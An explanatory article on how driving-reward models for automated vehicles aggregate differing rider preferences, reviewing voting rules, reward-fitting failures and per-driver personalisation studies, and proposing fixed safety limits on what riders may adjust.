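Suppose 55 riders like overtaking best, then easing off early, then braking late. They are in a hurry but dislike jolts. The other 45 prefer easing off, then braking late, then overtaking. If the developer asks only about overtaking and easing off, overtaking wins by 55 to 45. Once braking late is included, the shares of wins are as follows:

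| Manoeuvre | Against overtaking | Against easing off | Against braking late | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Easing off | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Braking late | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Once the developer adds a manoeuvre that nobody would choose first, easing off has the highest fitted reward, 0.53 more than overtaking, so the planner changes its choice. The model predicts that 63 per cent of riders prefer easing off to overtaking, but only 45 per cent do.

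This result is defensible, since everyone ranks easing off first or second, while 45 people rank overtaking last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from part of the group. But the outcome should not depend on how many stay-behind options the software happened to generate. Halpern and colleagues discuss the same problem when language models produce near-identical answers, and cite a reweighted version of the fit that deals with it.

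The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 55 claimed to like braking late more than easing off, their first choice, overtaking, would win with 55 per cent, ahead of braking late with 50 and easing off with 45. Ordinary riders are unlikely to work this out, but a fleet operator with thousands of accounts might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled fit ranks options by their average value to people if people's deviations from that average are independent from one option to the next and have the same distribution for each, subject to a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Driving can easily break the same-distribution condition, because people may disagree strongly about overtaking and hardly at all about a gentle alternative.

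They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons, even with unlimited data. The overtaking case with the half-measure shows why. All 100 riders rank the half-measure second whether it is worth 0.6 or 0.2, so if they answer consistently, their answers are identical in both cases. Yet its average value is the highest of the three at 0.6 and the lowest at 0.2. The Borda counts are 55 per cent for overtaking, 50 for the half-measure and 45 for staying behind, so a car using the pooled fit overtakes either way.

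### A linear reward can override everyone

A fitted reward that is restricted to a weighted sum of features can also rank one option below another even when everybody prefers the first, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Their example has two groups of people with opposing preferences and six options in two near-identical sets of three. The proof covers Bradley-Terry and many other fitting methods. It contains an incorrect value, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) report in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the error can be corrected and the result stands.

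A driving version needs only four manoeuvres and two features, time saved and discomfort. Of 100 riders, 60 care mainly about time and 40 mainly about comfort, but nobody likes discomfort. Each rider compares every pair of manoeuvres and answers consistently.

| Manoeuvre | Time saved (seconds) | Discomfort (points) | Rank for the 60 | Rank for the 40 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 9 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 0.49 |
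| Brake late | 1 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Ease off smoothly | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Ease off with a jolt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.02 |

The fitted weights are +0.034 for each second saved and +0.021 for each point of discomfort. All 100 riders prefer easing off smoothly to easing off with a jolt, but the reward scores the jolt higher. This happens because riders prefer braking late to easing off smoothly by 60 to 40, the same margin as for overtaking, although braking late saves only one second. Time saved cannot explain that margin, so the fit gives discomfort a positive weight. If the passing lane is full and the car has to ease off, the planner will add a jolt.

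If the fit could give each manoeuvre its own reward, it would avoid this mistake, because the smooth version wins more comparisons. But a planner constantly has to evaluate new trajectories, so it needs a formula based on features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that more flexible formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks, can fail in the same way.

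Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure as a trade-off between comparisons when the weights must stay small. Disagreement keeps the weights small because large reward differences fit conflicting answers badly. Comparisons between very different options, or of a kind that appears often in the data, then have the most influence on those weights. In the example, the options in the unanimous comparison differ by one point of discomfort, and that comparison is only one of six pairs. If riders made it three times as often, the weight on discomfort would become negative, as it should be.

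This suggests choosing more carefully which comparisons to show drivers. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the differences between the compared options are equally large and spread evenly across all directions. A developer can only approximate this, and the fitted reward may still go against majorities. For features on which everyone agrees, engineers can more simply fix the sign of the weight, for example by requiring the weight on discomfort to be negative.

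Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often such reversals occur in rankings of written statements on 500 questions, with five people ranking four statements per question. A linear Bradley-Terry reward reversed 2.24 per cent of the unanimous preferences and 22.71 per cent of the other majority preferences. Their alternative method, which directly penalises reversals, reduced these figures to 0.44 and 1.72 per cent. Those rewards used 768 features. A linear reward with d features can generally reproduce any ranking of up to d + 1 options, which is only eight trajectories for a driving reward with seven features. Reversals could therefore be more common in driving, but no comparable measurement from driving data is available.

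Ge and colleagues propose a different remedy, which counts how many other options each option beats in a majority vote. It then builds a ranking from the top down, using only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. In the table, this gives the same ranking as the 60. It removes the jolt, but the 40 who care about comfort have no influence except where everyone agrees.

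### Who is in the sample

An average also depends on whom the developer recruits. If 60 of 100 participants want a headway of 1.2 seconds and 40 want 2.4, the mean is 1.68 seconds. With a 70/30 split, it falls to 1.56, even though no driver's preference has changed. The median stays at 1.2 seconds as long as most participants prefer the shorter headway. If only 45 do, the median jumps to 2.4 seconds, while the mean rises only to 1.86. The midpoint between the two preferences stays at 1.8 seconds unless one group is missing altogether.

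In a small sample, the median can jump from the shorter gap to the longer one. If 40 per cent of a population want the longer gap, there is a 13 per cent chance that most people in a random sample of 20 will want it. The mean of such a sample is typically off by about 0.13 seconds.

Even a representative group can produce unrepresentative data, because a pooled fit gives equal weight to each recording or answer rather than to each person. If each of the 40 supplies twice as many recordings as each of the 60, the mean rises to 1.89 seconds. The developer can prevent this by giving every person the same total weight. Correcting a sample of 70 close followers and 30 others is harder, because the developer would have to know the true shares in the population to multiply each close follower's weight by 60/70 and everyone else's by 40/30.

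No weighting can account for people who are missing from the data, such as those who left Haselberger and colleagues' steering study with motion sickness. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the same danger with an imaginary chatbot that gives advice on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about grants for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out, which does great harm to the few who need it. A car company that learns from its early customers could similarly overlook people who get carsick easily or are afraid of lorries, if such people rarely buy the car.

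### Mean, median, vote or worst-off

The table shows the result of each aggregation rule in the two cases. The mean and worst-off figures assume squared loss for the gap. For overtaking, the median rule picks the manoeuvre with the highest median value.

| Rule | Following gap | Half-measure worth 0.6 | Half-measure worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.68 s | Half-measure | Overtake |
| Median | 1.2 s | Overtake | Overtake |
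| Majority vote | 1.2 s | Overtake | Overtake |
| Worst-off | 1.8 s | Half-measure | Half-measure |

The mean is the only one of these rules that takes everyone's strength of feeling into account. That is a good reason to use it when a choice slightly benefits many people and makes a few ill. But it only works if everyone's values are on a common scale, and people can influence it by exaggerating. If the 40 who want 2.4 seconds all claimed to want 4.2, the mean would be exactly 2.4.

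Exaggeration has no effect on the median here, because the 40 already ask for a headway above it. The median is therefore a sensible choice when people report their own preferences for a setting on a single scale, such as headway. Its weakness is that it ignores how far the minority's preferences are from it, so the car would follow at 1.2 seconds even if the 40 wanted 5 seconds.

A vote needs no scale, so it suits choices between distinct manoeuvres. With more than two options, it can pick one that most riders like less than another. If 40 riders want 1.2 seconds, 35 want 1.8 and 25 want 2.4, the most votes go to 1.2, although 60 of the 100 would prefer 1.8. The median is 1.8 seconds. Votes between pairs of options avoid this error but can produce a cycle, in which one majority prefers overtaking to easing off, another prefers easing off to braking late, and a third prefers braking late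 to overtaking.

Gölz and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, a rule that handles such circles by choosing at random, with probabilities set so that no single option would beat the lottery on average. Its worst-case loss of average utility is the smallest possible in their model. When people answer very reliably, that loss is about half the lower limit they prove for the Borda count. In both invented cases, one option beats all the others, so the lottery always picks it. Where there is a circle, the car would sometimes overtake and sometimes stay behind in identical traffic, which riders might find unsettling.

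The worst-off rule protects minorities, which matters most when the harm is serious, but it lets one person determine the outcome. If a single rider wants a headway of 4 seconds, the rule moves everyone's headway from 1.8 to 2.6 seconds. Distributional preference learning, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, allows a milder rule. It gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single one, so the software can choose the option whose low scores are least bad. In a test on chatbot answers, this reduced the share of prompts for which the reward favoured a harmful answer from 25 to 13 per cent, with almost no change in how well it judged helpfulness. In driving, it would make the car less likely to choose manoeuvres that some riders hate, even if most riders like them.

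### When one style is good enough

The case for a shared reward is strongest if most disagreement is mild. Both invented cases divide people into opposing groups, but preferences may cluster around a middle value. Suppose preferred headways follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.6 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4. The mean and the median are the same, and a car that follows at 1.6 seconds is within 0.6 seconds of what 87 per cent of people want. If people tolerate a difference of only 0.3 seconds, it suits 55 per cent. The mean is the best single choice here, but it could suit nobody if people formed two separate groups.

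Some evidence supports using one shared reward. Bıyık and Sadigh found similar weights among ten people, and in the highway study by Huang and colleagues, a shared reward achieved most of the improvement that personal rewards did. Pooling drivers' data also reduces the effect of individual mistakes, and a middle style may be close enough to what people want that they rarely think about it.

The Federal Highway Administration's simulator data are less encouraging. A car following at the median comfortable headway of 2.15 seconds would have been within 0.6 seconds of the chosen headway for between a quarter and a half of the participants. The participants were driving, and they might accept a wider range as passengers. The headways they chose also don't show how much they would have minded a different one.

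To check for disagreement among riders, a developer can ask them which headways they would accept every day, not only which they like best, and plot the answers before averaging them. Distributional preference learning offers another check by estimating how much of the variation in scores comes from the observed features rather than hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied one version of it to chatbot answers that people had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness. The features accounted for 89 and 77 per cent of the variation in the two sets separately, but only 53 per cent when the sets were combined. A similar drop after pooling different riders would suggest real disagreement, although inconsistent answers from a single rider also lower the figure.

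The method also shows which options have the widest range of scores. If riders differ mainly about overtaking and largely agree about gaps and braking, the developer could fit personal weights only for overtaking and keep the rest shared.

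## Learning a reward for each driver

A developer who decides against a single reward can offer riders a few ready-made styles, fit a separate reward to every person, or choose something in between. Coarse options need almost nothing from the rider but ignore most differences between people. Finer options can represent those differences but need data that a new rider has not yet produced. The table lists the options roughly from coarse to fine.

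| Option | What the rider provides | What changes in the car | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style labels | A choice among three labels | The recordings it learned from | Riders with the same label ask for opposite changes |
| Group or neighbour rewards | A sample of their driving | The feature weights, taken from similar drives | The rider's group changes from day to day |
| One style value | A slider position | One number that the planner receives | The rider moves the slider whenever the road changes |
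| Separately trained planners | A button press or spoken request | The part of the planner that produces the trajectory | Planning gets worse as the style gets stronger |
| Instructions turned into weights | A sentence | The trade-offs the planner learned for such sentences | Different sentences produce nearly the same driving |
| Stored corrections | About 20 corrections | A set of rules for particular situations | Collisions rise although each correction looked harmless |
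| Fine-tuning on one person | About an hour of driving | The last part of the planner | The result is no closer to this person than to others |

### Labels and groups

StyleDrive is a dataset of human driving that labels each recording aggressive, normal or conservative. *Driving Like Yourself* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first dataset with style labels for end-to-end driving, in which one neural network turns sensor data into driving. A developer can fine-tune a version of the network for each label by continuing its training on only the recordings with that label. The rider then picks a version.

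Dong and colleagues tried this with the aggressive recordings. They scored how similar two sets of drives were, where 1 means the sets have the same distribution of style measures. After fine-tuning, the network still drove more like the normal drivers than the aggressive ones. Its similarity to the aggressive recordings rose from 0.845 to 0.861, and its similarity to the normal ones fell from 0.944 to 0.931.

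Batches of recordings with the same label scored about 0.93 when compared with each other, and batches with different labels scored 0.61 to 0.80. This shows that the labels separate the recordings, but not that drivers within a label want the same thing. StyleDrive does not identify drivers, so only batches of recordings can be compared, and two large random batches from the same group would look alike even if the drivers in it had different preferences.

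Sun and colleagues grouped cars by how they were driven, rather than by existing labels. They used 270 trajectories of cars in German and American roundabouts and described each one by its acceleration, jerk, and how far its speed was from a target based on the curve of the road. They sorted the 210 training trajectories into three groups by similarity in these features and fitted a reward to each group. To predict a new car's path, the software observed the car, assigned it to a group and planned with that group's reward. The average error on 60 test trajectories was 8.67 metres, compared with 9.91 metres for a single reward.

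An alternative without fixed groups did better, with an error of 6.46 metres. It fitted a reward to every training trajectory, found the 19 trajectories whose features were closest to the new car's recent driving, and combined their reward weights, giving more influence to the closest. On artificial trajectories without noise, using only the closest trajectory had worked best, but on the real recordings the error fell as more were used. Sun and colleagues attribute this to noisy measurements and sparse data. Even when people really differ, a reward fitted to one short recording is too unreliable to use alone. The paper reports the result for 19 trajectories because that number worked best, so the advantage may be slightly exaggerated if the researchers chose it using the test trajectories.

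Each trajectory is one pass by an unidentified driver, so these groups classify drives rather than people. Such groups are enough to predict what another car will do in the next few seconds. But a car that drives for its owner needs a model of how that person drives over weeks, and it should not move them to a different group because they were late one day.

If each rider compares only one pair of manoeuvres, a developer may be unable to detect groups with different preferences. Suppose half the riders rank passing first, braking late second and easing off last, and the other half rank them in reverse. Riders then split 50 to 50 on every pair, just as they would if everybody guessed, so no method can tell the two cases apart from one answer per rider. If each rider ranks all three manoeuvres, only two of the six possible orders appear, whereas guessing would produce all six equally often.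 A developer who wants to find groups should therefore ask each rider for a ranking or several comparisons, and record who gave each answer.

### One style value

STAGE, the system by Liu and colleagues, gives each rider a single style value. During training, its network receives a traffic situation and a human driver's action in it. The network compresses the action into a style value and some other numbers, then learns to reconstruct the action from these and the situation. The other numbers capture variation that has little to do with style, such as the steering needed to follow a roundabout. When the car drives itself, there is no human action to compress, so the rider sets the style value with a slider from −1 to 1 and the software sets the other numbers to zero.

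To make larger style values mean more aggressive driving, the researchers train the style value with the Bradley-Terry formula, replacing "preferred" with "more aggressive". To save labour, they use a scoring rule to determine which of two actions is more aggressive, instead of asking people. The score rises with speed and throttle. If the nearest vehicle is within 20 metres, the score also rises as that vehicle gets closer and as the car moves away from its lane line, which the researchers treat as a sign of overtaking.

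The 20-metre limit restricts which headways the slider can reflect. At 10 m/s, the distance term covers headways of up to 2 seconds. At 30 m/s, it covers only those up to 0.67 seconds, so at that speed the score treats headways of 1.2 and 2.4 seconds alike unless speed or throttle also differs. None of the terms that Liu and colleagues list measures hard braking or jerk, so the slider would reflect a rider's braking preference only where it correlated with speed, throttle or closeness.

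In 20 randomly generated simulator scenarios, STAGE safely completed 92 per cent of the distance on average, compared with 79 per cent for a similar system with three discrete styles and 51 per cent for a network that copied the recordings. Results varied so much between scenarios that the lead over the three-style system could be due to chance. The evaluation did not include ratings from riders.

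Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the same style value can feel more aggressive on one road than on another. In their example, one value could mean full acceleration from a standstill or a slow turn at a junction, so a driver might have to keep adjusting the slider. They could give the value several dimensions, but they say this would need more data than they have. Two dimensions might be enough for motorways, since Itkonen and colleagues found two in Swedish drivers.

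### Separate planners and spoken requests

A rider may find it easier to say "I am running late for work" than to choose a number. In *Drive As You Like*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2025) use a language model to translate each such request into one of four styles: base, aggressive, conservative and comfortable. Each style has its own final layer, or head, in the planner, and all four share the rest of the network.

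The researchers first train the whole planner to imitate expert drivers and give every head the same starting weights. To specialise a head in one driving style, they generate several trajectories for the same scene, score them with a reward for that style, and adjust the head to make those scoring above the group's average more likely. The reward is a weighted sum of average speed, acceleration, jerk and following distance. The researchers choose the reward weights, so the method needs no style labels or data from the rider.

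| Head | Average speed (m/s) | Average jerk (m/s³) | Collisions in 2,000 scenes | Planning score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.59 | 2.66 | 17 | 87.2 |
| Aggressive | 12.50 | 2.43 | 24 | 74.3 |
| Conservative | 9.57 | 2.58 | 18 | 76.0 |
| Comfortable | 11.03 | 1.85 | 22 | 81.3 |

The speeds, jerks and collisions (converted here from percentages) come from recorded scenes in which the software scored the car's plan, but the car didn't carry it out. The planning score comes from one of several tests in which the car drove in simulation. All three specialised heads, including the conservative one, scored lower than the base planner in that test, though the comfortable head matched the base planner in another.

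The heads' names don't reliably indicate their trade-offs. The aggressive head produced less jerk than the conservative one, and the comfortable head was faster than the base planner. A rider who chose the conservative head to avoid jolts would feel more of them than with either of the faster heads.

Pushing a style too far also damages planning. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a conservative head with a reward that directly favoured low speed and gentle acceleration. After 20 rounds of training, average speed fell from 5.02 to 4.06 m/s, but the planning score dropped from 93 to 62. The first three rounds produced about a third of the reduction in speed and lowered the score by only two points. A developer should therefore check both style and planning quality after every few rounds, and stop when further changes in style reduce planning quality too much.

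Three language models chose the intended style for about 97 per cent of 1,000 test requests. Their choices usually matched the designers' labels, but riders may mean something else. Someone who is late and prone to motion sickness might want a faster route but gentle cornering, and choosing just one of the four heads may not provide both.

In *Drive My Way*, Wang and colleagues use instructions to adjust the reward more finely. They wrote nine instructions for each of 20 driving scenarios, covering three styles at three levels of directness. For each instruction, a language model proposes the reward's weights, preferred speed and limits, subject to upper bounds for each style, and experts then revise the proposals. The researchers train the planner on the resulting rewards, so it learns to drive differently after "I'm in a rush" than after a request for caution.

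They compared the system with its underlying driving model, with an imitation of the StyleDrive approach that reduces each instruction to one of three labels, and with a version of the system with fixed reward weights.

| System | Speed, aggressive to conservative (m/s) | Routes completed, aggressive to conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying driving model | 7.66 to 7.21 | 65.8% to 65.6% |
| Three labels | 7.23 to 6.82 | 60.9% to 62.0% |
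| *Drive My Way* with fixed weights | 7.86 to 7.75 | 71.0% to 71.1% |
| *Drive My Way* | 7.72 to 6.18 | 67.4% to 71.6% |

With fixed weights, the instructions hardly changed the car's speed, even though the limits on time to collision and comfort still varied. Changing the weights made the styles clearly different, but the car completed about 4 percentage points fewer routes when told to drive aggressively than when told to drive conservatively. Five people also watched clips and rated how well the driving fitted each instruction, but not whether they would want to ride in the car. *Drive My Way* received the highest ratings.

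Riders can also teach a car by correcting it. *RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the area around the car into a grid of 15 cells and gives each a risk level from 0 to 3. In personalisation mode, the system shows the user the grid and its proposed action, and the user can choose a different one, such as accelerating instead of keeping the current speed. The system stores the correction as a rule, for example to accelerate whenever the risk in front is below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. It applies these personal rules only when the overall risk in front and behind is below 0.75.

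About 20 decision steps were enough to teach the system a sporty style. In 30-second episodes on a simulated four-lane motorway, however, the sporty version avoided a collision in only 80 per cent of episodes, while the same system without the personal rules avoided one in every episode. The threshold did not prevent these collisions, probably because a choice that looks safe now can become dangerous a few seconds later. Accelerating towards a distant car is low-risk at first, but it leaves less room if that car brakes.

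### Fifty drivers and their personal models

Person2Drive, a benchmark from Dong and colleagues, tests the most individualised option by fine-tuning a driving network on one person's recordings. Fifty people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each drove four routes of about one kilometre, two of them eight times and the other two twice, for a total of 55 hours, or a little over an hour per person. The routes included junctions, roundabouts, merges and a motorway exit. Because everyone drove the same roads repeatedly, the researchers could separate differences between people from variation in one person's driving.

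They describe the style of a drive with ten measures, including longitudinal acceleration, lane-change frequency and time to collision. To compare two sets of drives, X and Y, they use a function, k, that equals 1 for drives with identical measures and approaches 0 as the measures diverge. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how alike the drives are within each set and between the sets:

MMD² = (average k within X) + (average k within Y) − 2 × (average k between X and Y)

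similarity = 1 / (1 + MMD)

Two sets with the same distribution have an MMD of 0 and a similarity of 1. Since k lies between 0 and 1, MMD is at most √2 and similarity is at least 0.41. A similarity of 0.68 is therefore less than halfway up the range from 0.41 to 1.

To personalise a car, the researchers start with a network trained on general driving data. They train a second, small network, called a reward model, to estimate the ten style measures from a trajectory and a map of the surroundings. They then adjust only the last part of the driving network, so that the estimated style of its trajectories moves closer to that of the person's own trajectories. The reward is based only on resemblance to the person's driving.

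| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| A person's drives with their other drives | 0.941 |
| One person's drives with another person's | 0.681 |
| The original network with the person | 0.665 |
| The network after ordinary fine-tuning on the person's drives | 0.676 |
| The network after fine-tuning with the style measures | 0.680 |
| Networks fine-tuned on one of three style groups | 0.613 to 0.617 |

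The gap between 0.941 and 0.681 is strong evidence that people differ in these measures. The researchers picked the ten measures because drivers differed most on them, so the gap is larger than it would be for a typical measure. If the repeated drives took place in one sitting, 0.941 overstates how consistent a person is from month to month.

Personal fine-tuning raised the network's similarity to its driver from 0.665 to 0.680, only about 5 per cent of the way to the driver's own consistency of 0.941. The personalised network resembled its driver about as much as another person would. Ordinary fine-tuning, without the style measures, produced about three-quarters of the improvement. The improvement was statistically significant, and the match became closer for 84 per cent of the 50 drivers on one route and 76 per cent on the other. For the rest, it stayed the same or got worse.

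Another table in the paper lists a similarity of 0.7055 for the same method, and the main text does not explain the difference. If the original network still scores 0.665, fine-tuning would have covered about 15 per cent of the distance. That table also lists 0.6811 for direct imitation, 0.6796 for preference learning and 0.6591 for inverse reinforcement learning. The paper's own method has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on the same ten measures that the score uses.

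The networks fine-tuned on style groups scored below the original network, which had received no personal data. Coarse labels could explain why a network fails to improve, but it is less clear why they would make it worse, so the choice of training data or the fine-tuning procedure may also have contributed. The result favours individual data over labels in this experiment but is weak evidence against labels in general.

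Dong and colleagues also asked 50 people to choose between the original and personalised versions. The personalised version was chosen by 76 per cent on the first route and 72 per cent on the second. With 50 people, the true shares could plausibly be from about 60 to 85 per cent, so a real preference is likely. The main text does not include the question they answered, which matters because people might not prefer to ride in the version that they find more like their own driving.

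Participants may also have liked the personalised version because it drove better. It scored 70 points for driving on these routes, compared with 58 for the original network. The original had learned from a different dataset, so an hour of anybody's driving on these roads might have improved it. The paper does not compare each personal network with one fine-tuned on all 50 drivers, and participants did not ride in a network fine-tuned on somebody else, so we cannot tell how much of the preference was due to personalisation.

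The personalised networks differed from one another in identical scenes, with similarities between drivers of 0.638 and 0.672 on the two routes. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks had captured individual behaviour, but networks can differ from one another without resembling their own drivers. A more direct test would compare every network with all 50 drivers and count how often its own driver is the closest match, which would happen one time in 50 by chance.

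### Partial pooling and new riders

Sun and colleagues' neighbours point to a remedy for the shortage of personal data, which is to borrow from other people. Partial pooling does this systematically by blending a person's data with the population's. For headway, the blend is

estimate = population mean + share × (personal mean − population mean)

The between-driver share is the fraction of the variance in drivers' average measured headway that comes from differences between drivers. With standard deviations of 0.4 seconds between drivers and 0.3 seconds within a driver, it is 0.64 after one drive and 0.90 after five.

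Suppose the population mean is 1.8 seconds and a new driver averages 1.0 second on the first drive. The estimate for that driver is then 1.8 − 0.64 × 0.8, or 1.29 seconds. If the driver still averages 1.0 second after five drives, the estimate falls to 1.08 seconds.

The table continues the example and compares the typical error of three approaches. The first ignores the personal data, the second uses only that data, and the third blends the first two.

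| Drives so far | Blended estimate | Error of population mean | Error of personal mean | Error of blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 s | 0.40 s | – | 0.40 s |
| 1 | 1.29 s | 0.40 s | 0.30 s | 0.24 s |
| 5 | 1.08 s | 0.40 s | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
| 20 | 1.02 s | 0.40 s | 0.07 s | 0.07 s |

Blending helps most in the first few drives and makes little difference after that. In this example, the population average has the same weight as 0.56 of a drive, the ratio of within-driver variance to between-driver variance. For an erratic driver with a within-driver standard deviation of 0.6 seconds, it has the weight of 2.25 drives, so the estimate after one drive moves only to 1.55 seconds.

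The method works for feature weights too. Suppose the three risk weights in the lorry example, −5, −15 and −30, are equally common in the population, so the average is about −17. A new driver eases off early once. Drivers with these weights would do so with probabilities of 10, 27 and 64 per cent respectively, so the best estimate of the new driver's weight moves to about −23. If the driver does the same on the next two occasions, the estimate moves to about −29. Pooling also stops the weight from growing without limit, as it would in a fit to this driver's data alone.

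The simple headway formula assumes that drivers' preferences cluster around the mean. If drivers instead form two groups, such as one that wants 1.2 seconds and another that wants 2.4, the formula pulls every driver's estimate towards a mean that may suit neither group. The developer should then estimate which group a driver belongs to and pool within that group. A driver who averages 2.4 seconds on a first drive almost certainly belongs to the second group, but one who averages 1.8 could belong to either, so the car should ask the driver or wait for another drive.

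Wang and colleagues had 30 people fill in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual trips, and then drive 20 simulated scenarios. They trained one network to represent the questionnaire answers and another to represent the driving, so that the two representations of the same person were close together and those of different people were far apart. The car can then estimate a new driver's style from the questionnaire alone, before their first drive.

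They trained on 25 of the drivers and held back five. To test the result, they sorted all the drivers into groups by style and checked how often the car's driving fell into the same group as the person it was meant to drive like. The paper's main comparison covers two drivers from training and two new ones. The car's driving fell into the right group in 92 per cent of test drives for the drivers from training and 83 per cent for the new ones. Ten evaluators also rated how closely the car's driving resembled each person's, giving 8.7 and 8.3 out of 10 for the drivers from training and 7.8 and 8.0 for the new ones.

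This is encouraging for a method that needs no driving data from the rider, but it was tested on only five held-back drivers. Matching a driver's group is also much easier than matching the individual. In the study by Haselberger and colleagues, questionnaires only weakly predicted measured driving. Part of the contrast between profiles comes from the training, which pairs each driver with the person whose profile is least similar and rewards the planner for treating them differently. A developer could start with such a profile instead of the population mean, but should let data from the first few drives override it.

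### Choices that designers still make

Personalisation moves some decisions from the designer to the rider, but designers still make many of them. In STAGE, the rider sets the slider, but the designers' scoring rule determines what the slider does. Fan and colleagues choose the reward for every head. In *Drive My Way*, a language model and a group of experts decide how much extra speed the instruction "I'm in a rush" should produce. Person2Drive uses ten measures chosen because drivers differ on them, though riders may care more about something else. Chen, Huang and colleagues let the user choose an action, but define in advance which situations a rule can cover.

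Even partial pooling involves such a choice, because the designers have to select the population. With a population mean of 2.2 seconds instead of 1.8, the new driver's estimate after one drive would be 1.43 seconds instead of 1.29. The effect shrinks as the car collects more data from the driver, so the designers' choice matters most for people who rarely use the car.

Designers also decide what counts as success. STAGE, Person2Drive and the driver profiles in *Drive My Way* all learn to copy how people drive, but passengers may not want a car that drives the way they do. Even if Person2Drive had reached a similarity of 0.941, some riders would have disliked being driven in their own style.

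A developer with data on both driving and riding can correct for this. Suppose earlier customers, as passengers in blind comparisons, chose headways that averaged 2.0 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds and a correlation of 0.5 with the headways they kept as drivers. The new driver's estimated driving headway after five drives is 1.08 seconds, so the best prediction of the headway they would choose as a passenger is 2.0 + 0.5 × (1.08 − 1.8), or 1.64 seconds. The car could start there and learn from the rider's choices.

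### Checking that it worked

A rider may approve of a personalised car for reasons other than the personalisation. A better test is to have each rider try three versions in random order, without being told which is which. One uses the rider's own reward, one the shared reward, and one the reward of another rider chosen at random. All three should have the same amount of training on the same kinds of road, and be tested on roads not used in training. After each pair of rides, the rider says which they would rather have every day.

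If riders like their own version and the stranger's equally, and both more than the shared one, the additional training has improved the driving in general, and everyone should get it. If they prefer their own version to both, the car has learned something personal. With 40 riders, at least 27 should prefer their own version to the stranger's, since riders choosing at random would produce that result only 2 per cent of the time. The personal version may still be worse for some riders even if it is better on average, so each rider should be able to return to the shared one.

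Collisions are too rare for a small safety test to be informative. Fan and colleagues' aggressive head collided in 24 of 2,000 scenes and the base planner in 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the true rates were 1.20 and 0.85 per cent, a developer would need about 13,000 scenes for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Near misses are more frequent. If they rose in the same proportion, from 10 to 14 per cent of scenes, about 1,000 scenes for each version would be enough, but this test would be useful only if near misses predict collisions.

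In Person2Drive, personal fine-tuning lowered the share of successful drives from 98.9 to 98.4 per cent. Dong and colleagues call this drop negligible, but it means that failures rose by almost half, from 1.1 to 1.6 per cent. On a separate set of difficult scenarios, the personalised network succeeded slightly more often than the original (15.5 per cent compared with 13.3), so the overall effect on safety is unclear.

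The test should cover complete journeys, because checking individual low-risk decisions would not reveal the collisions of the sporty *RESPOND* version. It should also include the most extreme settings the car permits and combinations of them, such as high speed with a short gap. The developer has to repeat the test whenever the car learns from new drives or corrections, since each update can produce an untested combination.

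## Limits on what a rider may choose

A rider who picks a short following gap also endangers the people in the car ahead, who had no say in the choice. Softer cornering affects hardly anyone outside the car. A developer can use this difference to decide which parts of the driving reward each rider may adjust and which stay the same for everyone.

### Sorting the reward by who bears the consequences

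1. List every feature weight, preferred value and limit that a rider's settings or data could change.
2. For each one, work out who is better or worse off if it moves in either direction: the rider, other passengers or people outside the car.
3. If only the people in the car notice, let the rider choose.
4. If people outside could get hurt or have to react, set a limit that protects them, and let the rider choose on the safe side of it.
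5. If the rider gets the benefit and somebody outside carries nearly all the risk, use one minimum standard for all riders.
6. Repeat the check for combinations, because two harmless settings can be dangerous together.

| Part of the reward | Who bears the consequences | What the rider may choose | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin comfort | Mostly the people in the car | Cornering, jerk and everyday braking | Full braking in an emergency |
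| Following gap | People in the car ahead and drivers behind | Any gap above the floor | The floor |
| Speed | Anyone the car could hit | Speeds up to the limit | The limit, and lower speeds where the view is blocked |
| Merging and overtaking | The driver behind in the other lane | How much time a lane change must save | How hard that driver may have to brake |
| Passing cyclists | Almost entirely the cyclist | More room, or a longer wait | The minimum distance and the highest passing speed |

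Even comfort preferences need limits. A rider who gets carsick might ask the car never to brake harder than 3 m/s². If the software applied that request in emergencies too, a car travelling at 30 m/s would need a gap of about 109 metres to stop safely behind one that brakes at 8 m/s². The comfort setting should therefore cover only ordinary braking.

A rider who chooses to go faster saves time but puts other people at more risk, even when the difference in speed is small. Suppose a car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². From 30 m/s it stops in 90 metres, but from 33 m/s it is still moving at 14 m/s (52 km/h) after the same distance.

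Passing a cyclist saves the rider a few seconds but puts the cyclist at risk. Rewards learned from riders reflect the cyclist's interests only as far as riders care about them. If the law or the developer sets a minimum passing distance of 1.5 metres, a rider could ask for 2 metres but not for 1. Choosing to wait longer before passing also affects the cyclist, who has a car behind them in the meantime.

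### Why a following gap is not private

In steady traffic, each car occupies its own length plus the gap in front of it. The number of vehicles that pass a point in an hour is

flow = 3,600 × speed / (speed × headway + vehicle length)

In perfectly steady traffic at 30 m/s, a lane of 5-metre vehicles can carry at most about 3,090 vehicles an hour if every driver keeps a headway of 1 second, and about 1,660 at 2 seconds. If half the drivers choose each headway, the maximum is 2,160, which is lower than the average of the two figures because the long gaps take up most of the road.

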